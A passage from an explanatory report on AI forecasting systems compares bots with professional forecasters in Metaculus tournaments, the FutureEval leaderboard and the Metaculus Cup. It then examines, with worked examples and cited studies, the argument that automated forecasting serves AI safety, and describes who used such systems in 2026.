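Metaculus has no comparison with professionals for fall 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the professionals were only narrowly ahead. The bots now did better on numerical questions (+3.5) and slightly worse on binary (−2.5) and multiple-choice ones (−5.0), though there were few questions of each type. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

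The two teams also agreed much more often. Judging by the width of the intervals, the score on a single question typically varied by about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by about 18 in spring 2026. Better bots could explain this, but so could easier questions, which leave less room to disagree. Metaculus gave the professionals questions that were slightly harder and more uncertain than the rest in the fourth quarter of 2024, but drew them at random in spring 2026. If the 2025 seasons also used harder questions, some of the improvement may come from the switch to random selection, though probably not all of it, since the bots improved by almost 19 points.

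The summer results don't show whether bots or professionals are ahead, since a true lead of several points for either group would fit the data. The change since spring was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). On the summer leaderboard of individuals, four professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

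These individual rankings add up points over all questions, so they favor people and bots that answer everything. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than six of the ten professionals had, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Answering fewer questions also makes its average less reliable, and it may have skipped questions on which it would have done badly.

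### The FutureEval leaderboard

FutureEval, the name Metaculus has used for its AI tests since February 2026, also includes a leaderboard of models, which measures something different from the tournaments. Metaculus runs each model with the same simple prompt and news from AskNews, and sets GPT-4o's score at zero. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year.

Before any model released in 2026 appeared on the board, Claude Opus 4.5 led the models with 19.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. The professionals scored 36.0 and the Metaculus community apparently scored 22.4. At the launch, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best model on the board in May, Gemini 3.1, was still slightly behind the community.

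The leaderboard can show a gap of many points while the tournaments show near-parity because the leaderboard tests plain models one at a time, and the tournament result comes from a team of the ten best custom bots. Astral Codex Ten extended the leaderboard trend to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for scaffolding, which put the best systems at about 31 against the professionals' 36. At 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months. This projection combines two rough estimates, and the spring tournament had already shown a smaller gap.

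### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported. The Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to anyone. The summer questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread beyond its passengers. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and Preseen's bot had come third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest.

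Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which fits the survey's finding that development time matters little.

A Cup ranking depends on which questions an entrant chooses to answer and how often they update, as well as on the quality of each forecast. Points go to those who are closest to the right answer for longest. In a Cup with 50 questions, an entrant who averages 20 points on 25 of them scores 500 and finishes behind one who averages 12 on all 50 and scores 600.

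Metaculus's own bots show the effect. In the spring 2026 Cup, a plain bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Every entrant who finished ahead of it was therefore in the group, but most of those it beat had forecast fewer questions.

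Frequent updating gives bots a further advantage. Suppose a question is open for 60 days and news on day 20 raises the right forecast from 50% to 95%. A bot updates at once, while an equally skilled person notices the news a week later. If the event happens, the bot scores 64 points better than the person on each of those seven days, which averages to about 7.5 points over the 60 days. Faster updating helps someone who needs a current forecast, but the score difference it produces is a poor measure of which of the two judges evidence better.

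Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is research, and writes that a model can do in half an hour work that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans. A year earlier, he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his view, but he now has a professional tie to Preseen, one of the competitors.

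Luck also plays a large part with only fifty questions. Partway through the summer Cup, just two of the people who had finished in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence of skill than one in first place, and AI systems held five of the top ten places at one point in August. But each company can enter several bots, which gives it more chances at a high rank.

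The Cup's human entrants were not the strongest available, since the best forecasters in the world don't necessarily enter. People also compete with help from AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats his company's AI as another professional and uses its forecasts to improve his own. In July, Good Judgment wrote that it had not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its client work, though it called the sample small. It also cited Metaculus's statement that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, but the spring results, published in September, made that statement out of date.

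Good Judgment is still right that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Even the Cup covers only about four months. Riviere believes that people still forecast better than AI over several years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

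## The argument that automated forecasting serves AI safety

The argument that automated forecasting serves AI safety predates the Berkeley systems. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, made it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a list of research problems. When Halawi and colleagues announced their system in 2024, they referred readers to that list for the safety motivation.

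Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a reliable technology can still be dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. Nuclear weapons worked as designed during the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turmoil led to several close calls. Advanced AI could create similar crises, in which leaders have to act fast on little information. The researchers therefore proposed tools that forecast events and tools that point out considerations leaders have missed, an approach they called speculative.

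Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, added that such tools could reduce the risks from highly persuasive AI. In an appendix to the Autocast paper, Zou and colleagues argued that better forecasts would make conflict less likely, and with it a rush to turn AI into weapons. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Institutions make better decisions when they have calibrated forecasts.
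2. Human forecasters are too slow and expensive to supply them.
3. Language models can supply them.
4. Work on forecasting models helps safety more than it speeds up AI capabilities in general.

### Whether forecasts improve decisions

The argument depends on forecasts improving decisions, but there is little evidence that they do. Zou and colleagues point out that climate forecasts shape government policy and that forecasts of the spread of COVID-19 led to lockdowns and border closures in 2020. Halawi and colleagues also use the COVID-19 example. Such forecasts come mainly from scientific and statistical models, whereas the Berkeley systems make judgmental forecasts. The examples also show only that forecasts changed decisions, not that they improved them.

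Critics doubt that judgmental forecasts have much influence. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argues that forecasting has not proven very useful, although the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, still funds it. Defenders reply that forecasting sites help find talented people, some of whom have gone on to do prominent work on AI. Automated forecasters would not provide this benefit, because it comes from contests between people.

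*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, by someone decision-makers pay to think about the future, offers an explanation for forecasting's lack of influence. Every decision already includes a prediction of its effects. People make this prediction largely unconsciously, after deciding what matters and what they can ignore. Forecasters usually start after that, so their questions are often not the ones the decision-maker cares about.

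The forecaster who writes *Telling the Future* agrees that the probability of a single outcome is hard to use. A leader also wants to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Asking a panel of people these questions is often too slow and expensive, but he thinks AI could make the answers cheap enough for anyone. This is a plausible reply to the critics, but it is a prediction about how leaders will behave, and the tests described so far measure only accuracy. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (2026), a paper on combining model forecasts with existing ones, includes the caveat that its gains concern accuracy, "not downstream decision quality".

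A more accurate forecast helps a decision only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Correcting an estimate from 40% to 50% improves the expected Brier score but doesn't change the decision, because the precaution is worth taking at either estimate. A correction from 3% to 8% improves the score less, but it makes the precaution worth taking.

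Supporters of this research acknowledge that forecasts can also make decisions worse. Zou and colleagues warn that leaders may treat a 3% chance as no chance, or put off acting until a forecast becomes more certain, even though preventing a disaster early is often cheaper. Users' confidence may also grow more than their knowledge, a form of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much). Phan and colleagues add that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. They thought a better interface could reduce automation bias.

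### Speed and cost

The claim that people are too slow and expensive is easier to defend. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to work on a problem, and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. Phan and colleagues' bot answers in seconds. Halawi and colleagues add that most human forecasts come with little or no explanation, whereas a model can write out its reasons.

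Speed matters most in a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, too short for a panel that needs weeks. But a system that relies on the news may have little information in a crisis. The public did not learn of the Soviet missiles until about a week after President Kennedy did. A bot like Phan and colleagues', which relies on published articles for recent events, would have lacked that information during the first week. A government could give a system its own intelligence reports, but tests based on public news don't show how well that would work.

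### What a model adds to a person's forecast

Language models could also help without replacing human forecasters. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a trial with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the value of a stock index, the dollar's price in rubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. They could consult an AI assistant while they worked.

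The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants. The first, GPT-4-1106-Preview, is also part of the Berkeley system and was told to act as a superforecaster. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

| Assistant | Average error | Improvement on control | Improvement without the Bitcoin question |
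|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts (control) | 0.89 | – | – |
| GPT-4 as superforecaster | 0.68 | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-4 with deliberate biases | 0.64 | 28% | 29% |

(The errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question.)

The deliberately biased assistant helped about as much as the good one, partly because of a single question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant was significantly better. But the researchers ran this comparison after seeing the data, and six questions are too few to settle which result is typical.

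The biased assistant probably helped because many people had no idea how large the numbers should be. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' results on some questions differed by up to a factor of 1,000. They had originally planned to trim only the control group's answers. When asked directly how many commercial flights would be in operation, the biased assistant gave an answer 46% too high. Yet the people who used it had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 for the control group.

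This limits what the trial can show about government analysts, who would not usually be guessing blindly. The researchers expected less skilled forecasters to benefit more, but their data did not consistently support this. However, the more skilled group was only the better half of the online recruits, judged on three short questions. The researchers also feared that a shared assistant would make people's forecasts too similar for averaging to work well, but they did not find consistent evidence of that.

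Every participant in the trial had an assistant. The researchers gave the control group a weak model to keep participants equally engaged, and argued that it was about as capable as the free chatbots of the time. The gain is therefore how much more a strong model that gives forecasts helped than a weak one that doesn't.

### Conditional and causal questions

By 2026, bots roughly matched professional forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Paleka and colleagues warn that performance on test questions may not carry over to real-world forecasting. Government decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how likely a serious AI accident would be if a country passed a certain law. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets have been slow to offer these, partly because they have to refund traders when the condition isn't met. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic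 offer conditional forecasts. AI systems have been weaker at these than at ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's staff expect them to improve gradually.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. A government might be more likely to pass an AI safety law after worrying signs, when accidents are already more likely. Suppose such signs appear half the time, and the chances are as follows:

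| Situation | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying signs | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| No worrying signs | 20% | 1% | 2% |

The law reduces the risk in both situations. But it passes mostly in dangerous situations, so the overall chance of an accident is 6.6% if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't. Someone who read these correct conditional forecasts as effects of the law would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

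The solution is to forecast each situation separately, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 situations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. The forecaster would still have to know which factors matter. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

Testing causal forecasts is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Games are simpler than politics, but they may still show how much worse models do on causal questions than on ordinary ones, if that difference is similar in the real world.

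### Rare and distant events

Many events that worry AI safety researchers are unlikely in any given year, and forecasting tests are poor at checking very low probabilities. Zou and colleagues quote Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%.

The Brier score needs many questions to distinguish accurate from inaccurate forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of each event is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster's expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, so the gap would reach two standard errors only after about 2,000 independent questions. If the true chance were 0.1% and the forecasters said 0.1% and 0.01%, it would take about 20,000. Even the logarithmic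 score reduces the 2,000 only to about 1,100.

Errors of this size can change whether a precaution is worth taking. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is 2%, but not when it is 0.2%. A system could do well on ForecastBench and still put the probability of a disaster on the wrong side of that 1% threshold.

Zou and colleagues argue that a tool could do more good by noticing risks that people wrongly ignore than by refining such estimates. An example is a danger that most people would give a one in ten million chance and a few would give a one in ten chance. Forecasting contests don't reward noticing these risks because somebody has to think of the question first, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed tools that suggest crucial considerations. Tools may have made some progress since. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder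 of Mantic, says that the most advanced systems can write their own questions about the future and then assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Forecasts of distant events have a similar problem, since few people want to wait decades to score them. Astral Codex Ten reports knowing of only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers people rather than AI systems. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Matching human forecasters on short-term tests therefore doesn't show that a system would be good at forecasting events in 2050.

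### Forecasting AI itself

Decisions about AI safety often depend on how fast AI will improve, which good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In an experiment that began in 2021, Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would achieve on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). They predicted 12.7% on MATH for mid-2022, but the actual best score was 50.3%.

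*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared more forecasters a year later. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself had made the best forecasts, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from a 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The superforecasters had at first given a 5% chance that any system would exceed 55% on MATH by 2024, but they raised their forecasts after the release of Minerva, a much better model.

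Steinhardt cautions that this evidence comes from only two tests. The tournament asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its forecasters partly against Metaculus's newer predictions. One encouraging result is that both he and the Metaculus crowd were well calibrated. Forecasting AI progress seems possible, but a good record in other subjects may not help much.

One explanation is that superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Extrapolating from ideas such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, may predict AI progress better. Astral Codex Ten cites a more recent example from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts see no special problem, because all questions about AI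 progress are related and several years of low forecasts could amount to one mistake that happens to affect many questions.

Automated systems may share this weakness, especially if they learned from human forecasts as the Berkeley system did. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff say that telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix the problem, because the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the implications. Astral Codex Ten considers people in AI safety much easier to persuade to use forecasts than politicians, but they would be asking about the subject on which forecasts have been least reliable.

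### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

A better forecaster is also a more capable AI system, so this research could hasten the dangers it is meant to reduce. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the research area tentative for this reason. In a questionnaire based on Hendrycks and Mazeika's framework, Zou and colleagues described the relation between forecasting and general capabilities as "currently unclear". They also acknowledged that their work helps research on general prediction and, through it, on planning.

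Zou and colleagues gave two reasons for working on automated forecasting despite the risk of speeding up general AI capabilities. First, IQ predicts people's forecasting skill only moderately, and hardly at all among the very intelligent, which suggests that forecasting is a fairly specific skill. Second, researchers could improve the system around a model instead of the model itself. If the work still sped up general capabilities, they advised safety researchers to stop.

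The comparison with IQ has not fit language models well. Halawi and colleagues observed that models "naturally" get better at forecasting as they improve in general, citing GPT-4-1106-Preview, which beat the older GPT-4-0613 by 0.02. Their table shows a smaller gap, 0.208 against 0.219, which could be chance. The newer model's training data also covered 19 more months, so it may have known more. Later evidence is stronger. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the choice of underlying model matters most, and that good engineering around it is worth about nine months of general progress.

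These results show that general AI progress improves forecasting, but not whether forecasting research speeds up general AI progress. Adding a news search or averaging several answers leaves the model unchanged, so most of the Berkeley system fits Zou and colleagues' advice. Fine-tuning does change the model, but Halawi and colleagues report only how well their fine-tuned model forecasts, so it is unknown whether it also improved at other tasks. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes, which Mantic uses, is closer to ordinary capabilities research, because AI companies could use the same questions to train their models to reason better.

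The stronger objection is that dedicated work may be unnecessary. If engineering puts a forecasting system nine months ahead of ordinary models, those models will reach the same accuracy nine months later without any help from safety researchers. Startups also have a commercial reason to build forecasting systems. Supporters can reply that the nine months could matter if a crisis comes during them, and that better models won't by themselves produce trustworthy tests or forecasts that leaders can use. This reply supports projects such as ForecastBench and research on conditional questions more than it supports building another forecasting bot.

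### Who uses the systems in 2026

Most of the first customers were not the institutions that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told the news agency AFP that hedge funds normally buy first because they move fast when they see a chance to make money. The AFP report, which The Straits Times published as *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, adds that some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Preseen's other co-founder, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. His profit is weak evidence that the tools are accurate, since traders who lose money with AI rarely make the news.

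Governments and other institutions use the systems too. Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry may develop. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's co-founder, thinks the systems could help decide which medical treatments to fund. In summer 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and Metaculus. The forecasts can't be compared directly because Mantic's were six weeks older than the latest expert ones. These examples show that institutions are interested, but not whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions.

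Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for people without expensive tools. If that happens, the Berkeley researchers could no longer use market prices as a measure of human judgment.

Veselovsky also worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that forecasts would correct misperceptions and prevent accidental escalation, which works best if every side has good forecasts. A government with much better forecasts than its rivals could instead use them to choose a moment to attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika limited their cybersecurity proposal to clearly defensive tools, but they set no such condition for forecasting, where it would be hard to apply. Phan and colleagues suggest that a forecasting AI could help policymakers judge the risk that China will steal OpenAI's model weights, the files that make up a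 trained model. Chinese officials could ask a similar system how likely the theft would be to succeed.
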